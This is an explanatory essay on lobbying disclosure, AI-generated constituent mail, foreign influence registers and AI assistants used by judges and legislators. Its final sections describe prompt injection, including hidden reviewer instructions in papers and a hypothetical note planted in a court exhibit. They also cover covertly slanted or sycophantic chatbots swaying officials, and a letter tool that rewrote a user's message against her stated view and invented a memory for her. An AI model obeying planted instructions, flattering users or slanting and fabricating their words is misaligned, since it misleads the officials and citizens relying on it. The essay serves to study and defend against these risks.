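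Disclosure does little against people prepared to commit a crime. In December 2022 Belgian police arrested Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the European Parliament, along with her partner and Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member who ran a human rights group called Fight Impunity. Police seized about €1.5 million in cash. Prosecutors suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid to influence the Parliament's positions. A few weeks before her arrest, Kaili had praised Qatar in a speech to the Parliament as a leader on labour rights. Panzeri agreed to plead guilty and cooperate, while Kaili and both governments denied wrongdoing.

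Fight Impunity was not on the Transparency Register. The register doesn't cover foreign governments, though some countries keep separate registers for foreign governments' agents. In 2023 the Parliament tightened its rules. Before then, only committee chairs and the lead members on a bill had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Now every member must publish meetings with lobbyists and foreign officials. Members declare their assets at the start and end of each term, and former members may not lobby the Parliament for six months after they leave.

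A police investigation uncovered the cash. A member who takes cash is unlikely to publish the meeting where she received it. The new rules still help a little, because a colleague or reporter who learns of an unlisted meeting can now show that she broke the rules without proving that she took a bribe.

### Letters from constituents

A hidden sponsor has good reason to pose as a constituent, because constituents don't have to register as lobbyists and legislators want to hear from them. The best-known test of whether a machine can pass as a constituent is Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment. Students and GPT-3 wrote to state legislators as invented constituents, in emails about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

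Brookings reports that legislators answered machine-written and student-written emails at the same rate on three of the six issues, including guns and health care. On education, the machine-written emails got more replies. Some legislators later said they spot fakes by looking for missing local details. In the smallest districts, they may also notice that they don't recognise the sender's name.

This result comes from a model that is now very old. A current model can search the web for the name of a closed clinic or a flooded road, so missing local detail is a much weaker clue than it was in 2020. No one appears to have published a replication with a recent model. Kreps has since studied messages from legislators to constituents, and The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that constituents trusted legislators more when AI helped personalise the replies.

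Letters that look individual also seem to influence lawmakers more. ModernAction, a service that helps people write to Congress, cites a finding that 92% of staff say individualised messages influence undecided lawmakers, while 56% say the same of form letters. These figures reflect the staff's own impressions, and the company benefits from the finding. If the figures are roughly right, campaigns have good reason to use AI to vary their letters.

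### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The emails came through CiviClick, which calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a consultant, ran the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

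Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had written.

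The agency called its check inconclusive. Five replies are too few to estimate what share of the emails were forged, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to answer. After the Los Angeles Times published its article, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that AI had not written these letters and suggested that the people who denied sending one had forgotten. Planning Magazine reports that the agency examined language patterns and metadata but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the comments.

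People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But board members faced other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the same article, notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened to take the board to court. About 250 people also attended the meeting in person or online, and many of the rules' opponents worried about the cost.

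In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named in them hadn't sent them, according to Takemura. A watchdog group obtained 85 emails sent to the San Francisco Bay Area's air board through another platform that advertises AI. The Sierra Club (2026), which is campaigning for stricter rules, says the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them used people's names without their consent. These cases show that someone misused real identities, but not that a language model wrote the emails, which a mail-merge program could also have produced.

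A 2026 campaign for Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery shows more clearly what AI adds. The campaign's website offered to help people write to California's attorney general, who was suing to block the deal. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a film archivist describes typing a message of support for the lawsuit. The software drafted a letter in her name that urged the attorney general to drop his opposition and included a memory she had never described, of struggling to find work.

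The site let her review the letter, and she didn't send it, though a less attentive person might have. The founder of the company that supplied the software is a registered lobbyist, and he declined to say who was paying for the campaign. This is one person's account in an opinion article, but it describes a method an identity check would miss, because the sender is real and lives where she says she does.

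Nobody knows how common such campaigns are. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) collected 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions of AI increasing the number or complexity of requests to governments. Their definition includes honest requests. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, about 90% of the cases involved longer or more complex requests, and 60% involved a higher number of requests.

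### Who gets through

The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that it does not oblige officials to listen or reply. A legislator may therefore filter her mail, though whether she should depends partly on what a representative's role is.

A legislator can be seen as a delegate, who votes as her constituents want, or as a trustee, who uses her own judgment on their behalf. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view to the voters of Bristol in 1774. Fake letters harm a delegate by misleading her about how many constituents hold an opinion. A trustee cares less about how many people wrote than about whether their claims are true, so an invented story or a hidden sponsor is more likely to mislead her.

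Even before AI, lawmakers' inboxes were a poor guide to public opinion. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) reported that 22% of American adults in a survey said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He thinks the true figure is about one in seven, because people exaggerate how active they are. Education is one of the best predictors of who takes part. Among 219 respondents who had made contact, half had sent an email and about a fifth had used an advocacy website or app, according to Ohio State University (2025).

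Campaign donations help people get meetings with lawmakers and their senior staff. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials, including members of Congress, made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment measured access, not votes, and took place before today's AI chatbots.

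If a legislator's office stops reading mail it can't verify, ordinary citizens lose their only way to reach the legislator, while donors and professional lobbyists keep their meetings. If the office keeps reading everything, the campaign with the best software takes up most of the staff's time. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) separates requests that benefit everyone, such as reporting a pothole, from zero-sum ones, in which one person's success is another's failure. Letters about a bill are often zero-sum, so when one side automates, the other is under pressure to do the same, and people who write without automation get less attention.

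A caseworker for one British member of parliament says that AI plays some part in half of the emails her office receives, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports that another member's office no longer answers campaigns in which people click a button to write to their representative. That gives staff more time for people with individual problems. But a real constituent who clicked the button because she didn't know what to write also gets no answer, while a campaign that uses AI to vary every letter may get through.

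### Ways to keep the door open

An office could ask people to prove they live in the district. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity checks into the most exposed government services and limiting the number of requests per person. Such checks would stop invented constituents, but they would not have stopped the merger letter.

Identity checks also create a record of who told a legislator what. A civil servant who wants to warn a senator about an illegal order may stay silent if her name goes into a database. In California, people may comment at local public meetings anonymously or under an alias. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, raised this point against a bill on AI-generated comments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an awkward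 request by declaring the sender an AI.

An independent body could check people's addresses and give each person a code that reveals only their district, so that legislators can recognize constituents' letters without learning who wrote them. People could still sell their codes, and those without official papers might not get one. A legislator can limit the damage by using verified letters to judge how many constituents hold a view, while still reading unverified anonymous letters for their facts and arguments. She then has no reason to ignore an anonymous warning from a civil servant, which matters even if nobody else has written.

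Requiring campaigns to disclose their sponsors would help when they work through real people. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law, which it read as covering pressure through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". The present Act has no equivalent, and in 2007 the Senate removed a proposal to make paid organisers of such campaigns register. Such a rule would have required the gas-heater and merger campaigns to name their funders, if it had also covered campaigns aimed at regulators and state officials.

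The objection to disclosure is that unpopular groups may need to keep their supporters secret. The Supreme Court accepted this in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it protected the civil rights organisation's membership list from a hostile state. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring only large funders to identify themselves. The threshold should depend on how many messages a campaign sends as well as how much it spends.

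Disclosing automation is less useful. A California law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids knowingly using AI to make it look as though a person contacted a government agency when they did not. It lets people use AI for their own messages if they send no more than an ordinary person might (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The ban would not apply to someone who forged 20,000 letters with ordinary software. It may not cover the merger letter either, since a real person would have sent it. A general duty to label AI-written text would also burden a disabled constituent who relies on a chatbot, because staff might take her letter less seriously.

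A legislator can gauge opinion by inviting a random sample of constituents to a discussion, instead of relying on who writes in. Neblo and his colleagues tested this in 2006, when 12 members of the US House held online discussions about immigration with constituents the researchers had recruited. A simpler method is to poll the district. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave half of New Mexico's state representatives the results of a survey of their own districts before a vote on spending (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). Those who saw the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

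That result comes from real votes by serving legislators. It also means that someone who could fake a district poll might change how legislators vote, so legislators need to know who paid for a poll and how the pollster found the respondents. Privacy is harder to protect in a small discussion group. If the organisers publish the names of 30 participants, a lobbyist can have AI profile and write to each of them, but outsiders can't check that the participants were chosen at random if the names are secret.

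Citizens' assemblies have the same difficulty over a longer period, because their randomly chosen members meet for months before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban the next year. The organisers removed seven members after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of at random. Assembly members also lack the staff and security advice that legislators have, and voters cannot remove them. An assembly is therefore safer as a source of advice than as a replacement for the legislature's vote.

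Legislatures could also hire more people to read and answer the mail. Research described by the University of Michigan's Ford School found strong evidence that legislators help constituents more when they have more capacity, particularly more staff. Hiring would cost money, and staff can't keep up with unlimited automated mail, but no one would have to prove who they are before a lawmaker will listen.

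## Foreign influence registers and intelligence warnings to legislators

Most lobbying registers leave out foreign governments, a gap that the Qatar affair exposed in Brussels. Several democracies therefore keep a second register for people who do political work for a foreign principal (a foreign government, party or controlled body). Security services also warn legislators about people who hide such a connection.

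### How the British register works

The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since 1 July 2025, requires a consultant who lobbies a member of parliament for a foreign ministry to register the arrangement, but it doesn't ban any activity. An arrangement can be any kind of agreement, even an informal one, according to the Home Office's *Sector specific guidance*.

The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has two tiers. The political influence tier applies to every foreign state, including allies. According to the Home Office's *What is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, it covers gifts of money or services, public statements that don't make clear which state is behind them, and messages to ministers, members of parliament and election candidates. People must register an agreement within 28 days of making it or risk up to two years in prison.

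The enhanced tier applies to foreign states and state-controlled bodies that ministers have specified for closer scrutiny. In July 2025 all of them were Russian or Iranian, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. Anyone acting for one of them must register both political and non-political work within 10 days of the agreement and before the work begins. The maximum sentence for failing to register is five years in prison.

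Both tiers apply only when the foreign state directs the activity. Direction means an instruction, although a request can count if the state is paying the person or has some other power over her. If an embassy pays a consultant to get a clause removed from a bill, she must register. A professor who agrees with the embassy and writes to a legislator on his own initiative does not have to register, even if the embassy once gave his institute a grant with no instructions attached.

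Most enhanced-tier registrations stay off the public register unless they involve political influence, according to the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme enhanced tier*. The Home Office (2025) also withholds entries that could harm commercial interests or put someone at risk. A legislator who finds no entry for a visitor therefore can't rule out that a foreign state sent the visitor.

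### The American and Canadian versions

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act dates from 1938, when Congress was worried about foreign propaganda. It covers anyone who acts "under the order, request, direction, or control" of a foreign principal (quoted in Bush School, Texas A&M University, 2025). The principal can be a foreign government, company or private citizen.

Agents registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) must list their contacts with officials, which the American lobbying law doesn't require. But many people who represent foreign companies can register under the lobbying law instead and disclose less. FARA registrations fell sharply after Congress created that exemption in 1995, according to Mondaq's *A History Of FARA Registration*.

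Canada's register opened on 4 August 2026. It covers people who act "in association with" a foreign principal as well as those who take direction from one (Fasken, *Canada's Foreign Influence Registry*).

| Scheme | Required link to the foreign principal | Time to register | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, political tier | Direction by any foreign state | 28 days | Two years in prison |
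| UK, enhanced tier | Direction by a specified state or body | 10 days, and before work starts | Five years in prison |
| United States | Order, request, direction or control | 10 days | Five years in prison |
| Canada | Direction or association | 14 days | C$1 million without a trial; prison in serious cases |

An independent commissioner runs Canada's foreign influence register, whereas the Home Office runs Britain's and the Justice Department runs the American one. Both departments answer to the government of the day.

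American prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under the Act in the half-century before 2016. They became more active after Russia interfered in that year's election. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told them to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and left the rest to civil enforcement and guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) describes the reduced emphasis on enforcement as the theme of 2025.

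### What the registers have recorded

Australia's registration scheme began in December 2018 and has the most discouraging record. Malcolm Turnbull, who was prime minister when parliament passed the law, told a parliamentary committee that nobody had registered a link to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates influence abroad, though he was certain such links existed. The committee concluded in 2024 that the scheme had failed in its purpose, and the government agreed. Nobody had been prosecuted under it.

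Australian prosecutors have won a conviction under a foreign interference law that is separate from the country's foreign influence register. Di Sanh Duong, a community leader in Melbourne, had arranged a hospital donation to cultivate a federal minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. A jury found him guilty in December 2023 after an investigation that did not depend on the register.

The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the British register had 11 public entries on 5 March 2026 (*Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, 2026). Before the scheme began, officials forecast an average of 13 political registrations a year, with many more in the first year. Eleven entries in eight months is close to the forecast average, but there is no sign of the expected first-year rush.

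The forecast is a poor measure of the scheme's success because the scheme could match it while missing nearly everyone it was meant to expose. According to the Home Office's impact assessment, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2023), officials counted how many registrations abroad would have met the British test. They found about one a year in Australia and up to 25 a year in the United States, and used the midpoint as the forecast.

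Jarvis refused to give figures beyond the public register. He said an annual report, due as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026, would give the registrations in each tier and the number of people charged and convicted. The Home Office had expected fewer than five criminal cases a year. Some allegations come from outside the government. In October 2026 the opposition politician Alicia Kearns asked police to examine an Iranian state television channel's British company, according to UA.News' *UK police complaint filed over HispanTV structure*. The company had described itself as dormant since 2012.

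Canada's register has started even more slowly. It had received about 30 submissions by its first deadline on 3 October 2026, against an official estimate of 2,422 people and businesses, according to Global News' *Canada’s new foreign agents database has received just 30 registrations*. *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows* (Bronskill, 2026) gives a lower official forecast of 1,767 registrants a year. The submissions received by the deadline were less than 2% of either figure.

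The commissioner, Anton Boegman, said that the rules were new and that he didn't know how many people they covered. Only two entries were public, one from South Korea's honorary consul in Alberta and the other from a woman who had worked on educational events for the US State Department, according to the Western Standard's *Foreign influence registry receives only 30 filings*. Neither seems to have been trying to hide a foreign connection.

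### Why secret agents don't register

A public relations firm with a foreign client has good reason to register, because a conviction for failing to do so would ruin its business. But someone secretly working for a foreign intelligence service already risks prison, and registering would end the operation. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) concede that a register is "not a single solution" to foreign interference.

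AI could make the problem worse by replacing the people who have to register. Global News' *Canada's foreign influence registry is now active. Here's how it works* explains that in Canada the duty to register falls on the person who makes an arrangement with a foreign principal, not on the principal. A foreign ministry used to need a consultant or community leader who could approach a legislator without arousing suspicion. If it can have a language model write to her as an invented constituent, nobody in her country has to register, and there is nobody there whom the police could arrest or who might decide to confess.

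A register still helps when a foreign state relies on a local person. Suppose the police find a record of payment and messages in which a foreign official tells a legislator's aide to get an amendment dropped. An espionage charge might require evidence about what secrets the aide passed on, which could expose an intelligence source. To prove a failure to register, prosecutors can concentrate on the agreement, the lobbying and the missing entry. The Home Office's impact assessment lists this among the scheme's main benefits and adds that police may be able to step in before any damage occurs.

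Espionage can be hard to prove. In September 2025, British prosecutors dropped spying charges against a former parliamentary researcher and another man, both of whom had denied the charges. Prosecutors could not get the evidence they needed from the government that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. A registration offence wouldn't require such evidence, but it might not fit a similar case, because passing on information is not political influence and the enhanced tier did not cover China in July 2025.

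The British government wanted a lesser offence it could use when it couldn't prove espionage. American policy gave up much of this benefit in 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to use the American offence only in cases that resemble espionage.

The UK's separate register of consultant lobbyists also has a gap, because lobbyists based abroad can avoid registering through an exemption linked to value-added tax. Philip Rycroft's independent review, *The Rycroft Review* (2026), recommended removing the exemption for them. The government is considering reforms, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026). Closing the gap would mainly bring in professional firms, which are the most likely to comply.

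### How governments use these laws against critics

Russia passed its foreign-agent law in 2012 for organisations that received foreign money and took part in politics, which it defined very broadly. It later extended the law to news outlets and individuals, and since 2022 the authorities have needed only to claim that someone is under foreign influence. Those listed must label what they publish. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, to close for breaking the labelling rules.

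Georgia's 2024 law required media and civil society groups to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power if they got more than 20% of their funding from abroad. This applied even to groups that made all their own decisions. In 2025 the ruling party added a law, with prison sentences of up to five years, that it presented as a translation of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. The wording of a law therefore offers little protection if the courts and prosecutors who apply it are not independent.

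These laws can also cut gatekeepers off from honest information. A legislator deciding whether to extend emergency powers may rely on a human rights group's evidence of police abuse. If the government has labelled the group a foreign agent, she may ignore its evidence or be afraid to meet its staff.

The UK requires proof of direction, which gives some protection because foreign funding alone isn't enough to require registration. Canada's "association" test is looser and leaves more to the commissioner's judgment. When a member of parliament raised the danger to civil society, Boegman replied that the law applies only to arrangements with a foreign principal to influence a political or governmental process.

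The United States may be moving towards wider use of its Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly warned that unregistered foreign agents could face civil or criminal liability (Izant and Turgeon, 2026, *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*). An administration that prosecutes few cases but threatens many people can choose which critics to frighten. Publishing the reasons for each prosecution, and for each decision not to prosecute a similar case, would make that harder.

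### Private briefings and named alerts

A security service can warn a legislator without waiting for anyone to register or commit a crime. In a defensive briefing, officers privately tell her who may be trying to influence her and what to watch for. In 2015, the FBI gave Congressman Eric Swalwell such a briefing about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese agent who had helped raise money for his campaign. He cut off contact with her, and the FBI did not accuse him of wrongdoing.

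The FBI's private warning to Representative Eric Swalwell, a Democrat, became public in 2020. In 2023 the Republican speaker of the House cited the case when he kept Swalwell off the intelligence committee. Legislators who expect a private warning to damage their careers in this way have a reason to avoid the FBI.

Briefings can also be too vague to use. In August 2020 the FBI warned Republican senators Ron Johnson and Chuck Grassley that Russia might be targeting them with disinformation. The senators were investigating the family of Joe Biden, then the Democratic presidential candidate. Johnson said the briefers offered no specific evidence, and both senators complained when news of the briefing reached the press. The FBI may have been protecting a source, but without details the senators could not easily distinguish the warning from an attempt to discredit their investigation.

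Some intelligence warnings name a person and go to the whole legislature. On 13 January 2022 the Speaker of the House of Commons sent members a warning from MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about Christine Lee, a London solicitor. MI5 said she was working with the Chinese Communist Party's United Front Work Department and had arranged donations to politicians on behalf of people in China and Hong Kong.

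The Labour MP Barry Gardiner had received more than £500,000 from Lee over several years, mostly to pay his staff. Lee's son worked in Gardiner's office and resigned that day. Gardiner said he had told the security services about the donations. They had been declared, so members could already see that the money came from Lee, but only MI5 could tell them whom it thought she was working for.

Prosecutors never charged Lee, and the home secretary said at the time that her conduct fell short of a crime. Lee sued MI5, arguing that it had acted for political reasons and violated her rights. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence, rejected her claim in December 2024. The tribunal gave her some chance to challenge the alert, but its ruling came almost three years after MI5 had named her to every member of parliament.

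On 18 November 2025 MI5 warned members and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. It said China's Ministry of State Security was using them to pose as recruiters and build relationships with people in and around Parliament. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation. The government announced a plan against political interference and espionage the same day.

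Naming Lee gave members lasting protection against her, since she could hardly return under another name. But the people behind a fake profile can replace it in minutes, and with AI they can run hundreds at once. A warning that describes the method, such as an unknown recruiter offering well-paid consultancy work, should therefore stay useful for longer than a list of names.

Intelligence can also be wrong or overstated. In June 2024 a committee of Canadian parliamentarians reported that some of their colleagues had knowingly helped foreign states, but did not name them, which left the whole parliament under suspicion. In January 2025 a public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue found no evidence of traitors in Parliament and concluded that the committee's report had overstated some of the intelligence.

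A government that controls its security service could also use an alert to keep legislators away from a critic. Having a judge or a cross-party committee with access to classified information review the evidence before an alert goes out, or within days if the threat is urgent, would reduce this risk. The same concern applies to the National Centre for Information Defence that the UK planned in 2026. A national centre can spot a coordinated campaign that no single legislator's office would notice, but opposition members need a reason to believe it would also tell them about a campaign that helped the government.

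### Do warnings reduce AI persuasion?

Security warnings usually concern a person or a fake profile. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether warning people about AI itself makes them harder to persuade. They ran two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, and the results have not yet been peer reviewed.

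Participants rated their views before and after talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as gun checks or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models can be told to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Others in the second experiment also read a specific warning that revealed which side the chatbot would argue for. The control groups saw no warning.

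| Experiment and warning | Reduction in attitude change (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen topics, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen topics, general and specific warning | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, so about half of it remained. The evidence that warnings help is much firmer than any estimate of how much persuasion is left. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who saw no warning. The chatbots also argued against most participants' starting views, so some of the movement may have come from extreme answers drifting back towards the middle rather than from persuasion.

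The effects of the general and specific warnings did not differ significantly. If the same is true for legislators, a security service could give them some protection without revealing what it knows about a particular campaign. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, and the specific warning only told people which way the chatbot would argue. MI5's alert about Lee told members who was behind the money, which is a reason to refuse a donation regardless of the donor's arguments.

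Warnings did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warnings helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, so a warned legislator might discount accurate evidence along with the manipulation. The participants also read the warning just before talking to what they knew was an AI. A legislator might receive an email from an invented constituent months after a security briefing, with nothing in it to remind her of the warning.

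## AI assistants used by judges, legislators and officers

An official who asks her own AI assistant to research a case or shorten a report has more reason to trust the answer than if a chatbot had contacted her. Warnings about hostile chatbots prepare her only for conversations that someone else starts. Contact rules and lobbying registers don't capture her exchanges with the assistant, because no outsider has approached her.

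### How many officials use them

The best figures on AI use concern American judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges chosen at random from 1,738. Of the 112 who replied, over 60% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

Nearly four in five of the sampled judges did not reply, and they may differ from those who did. The share of all 502 who use AI could be anywhere from 14%, if no nonrespondents use it, to 91%, if all of them do. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but the reported margin of error of 9 points covers only random sampling error. The answers also conflict. In reply to another question, 51% of respondents said they don't use AI in their work, though 15 of those judges had just reported using one of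 the tools.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only 4.5% of the judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% said they used it to make them. A research tool can still influence a ruling, because it affects which precedents the judge reads. Judges reported more AI research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and some didn't know what their staff did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use in their chambers.

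For legislatures and armed forces, there is clearer evidence of access to AI assistants than of their use. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that it would give staff Microsoft's Copilot, 18 months after barring them from using it over fears of data leaks. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. Neither announcement shows how often legislators or commanders consult a chatbot about a decision. However, Major General William Taylor, who was leading the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he was using a chatbot to help him make better decisions.

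### Two court orders with invented quotations

In 2025 two federal judges issued orders containing AI-generated errors. Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, and Julien Neals in New Jersey ruled in a shareholder lawsuit. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

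One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft his order. An intern in Neals' chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. Both judges said their chambers had released a draft before completing the usual checks. Neals has since issued a written ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and staff must attach a printed copy of every case the draft cites.

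These incidents show weak review, and nothing suggests that anyone was trying to influence the judges. Lawyers caught the mistakes because anyone could look up the quotations and see they were false. A slanted draft that cited real cases accurately would be much harder to catch, even if a printout of every cited case were attached.

### How influence gets into an answer

A supplier can train a model to favour one side, or give it standing instructions that users never see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the remarks were out of place. They would be much less likely to notice an instruction to describe emergency powers a little more favourably.

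Outsiders can influence an AI assistant through the documents it reads. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions written into the document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. An American judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, has used the same method openly. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*, she ended an order of 30 November 2026 with a footnote instructing "any AI agent reading this Order" to remind users that courts generally disapprove of relying on AI during oral argument.

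A litigant could hide a similar note in an exhibit, instructing the judge's AI assistant to treat the litigant's evidence as undisputed. The opposing lawyers receive the same file and might find the note. When legislative staff feed hundreds of submissions on a bill into an AI assistant, there is usually no opposing lawyer to check the submissions for hidden notes.

Models also tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy, which can make an assistant a poor check on what an official already believes. When a South African judge, E Bezuidenhout, suspected that lawyers had cited cases that did not exist, the judge entered one of the citations into ChatGPT as a test. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant, according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which people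 trusted sycophantic models more and often called them "objective" or "fair". An officer who hopes an order is lawful could easily mistake a model's agreement for independent judgment.

A summary can mislead through what it leaves out. Suppose a judge ruling on a governor's emergency powers asks an AI assistant for a two-page summary of a 900-page record, and the summary omits a memo in which the state's police chief wrote that the danger had passed. Every sentence in the summary is true, and she can discover the omission only by reading the record or the brief opposing the governor. An invented detail is easier to catch. One judge in the Northwestern survey had heard of an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified, an error anyone could find by checking the transcript.

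### Do slanted assistants change decisions?

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 members of the public, all American Democrats or Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and then made a final one. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean liberal or conservative.

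Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. In a second task, on obscure political topics, slanted chatbots changed opinions in some cases but not others.

Among people given a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised that it was biased. Their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as public safety or fairness, so an official watching for high-pressure persuasion would probably not have noticed any.

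Writing tools can have a similar effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Some saw slanted AI suggestions for completing their sentences. On a five-point scale, their views ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored than those of people who wrote without AI. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

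*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1,500 participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone feeling pushed. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they saw.

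A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not protect people in the autocomplete experiments, but Orchinik and Rand's warnings roughly halved the effect of a chatbot that openly argued a case. One possible reason for the difference is that people don't recognise a suggested half-sentence as an argument.

All these participants were members of the public, and the mayor experiment measured only immediate effects. A judge who reads opposing briefs gets ideas from both sides, which should weaken a slanted assistant's influence. An aide drafting a legislator's speech alone may not have opposing arguments to compare with the assistant's suggestions.

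### How easily advocates sway an AI judge

An assistant from an honest supplier can still give bad advice if it is too easily swayed by the arguments it reads. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how easily models are swayed, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the real judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either side. Four AI models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty combinations of model and reasoning setting then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

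The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if skill made no difference. The better advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against the weakest.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In another test, they had each model decide a case without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result.

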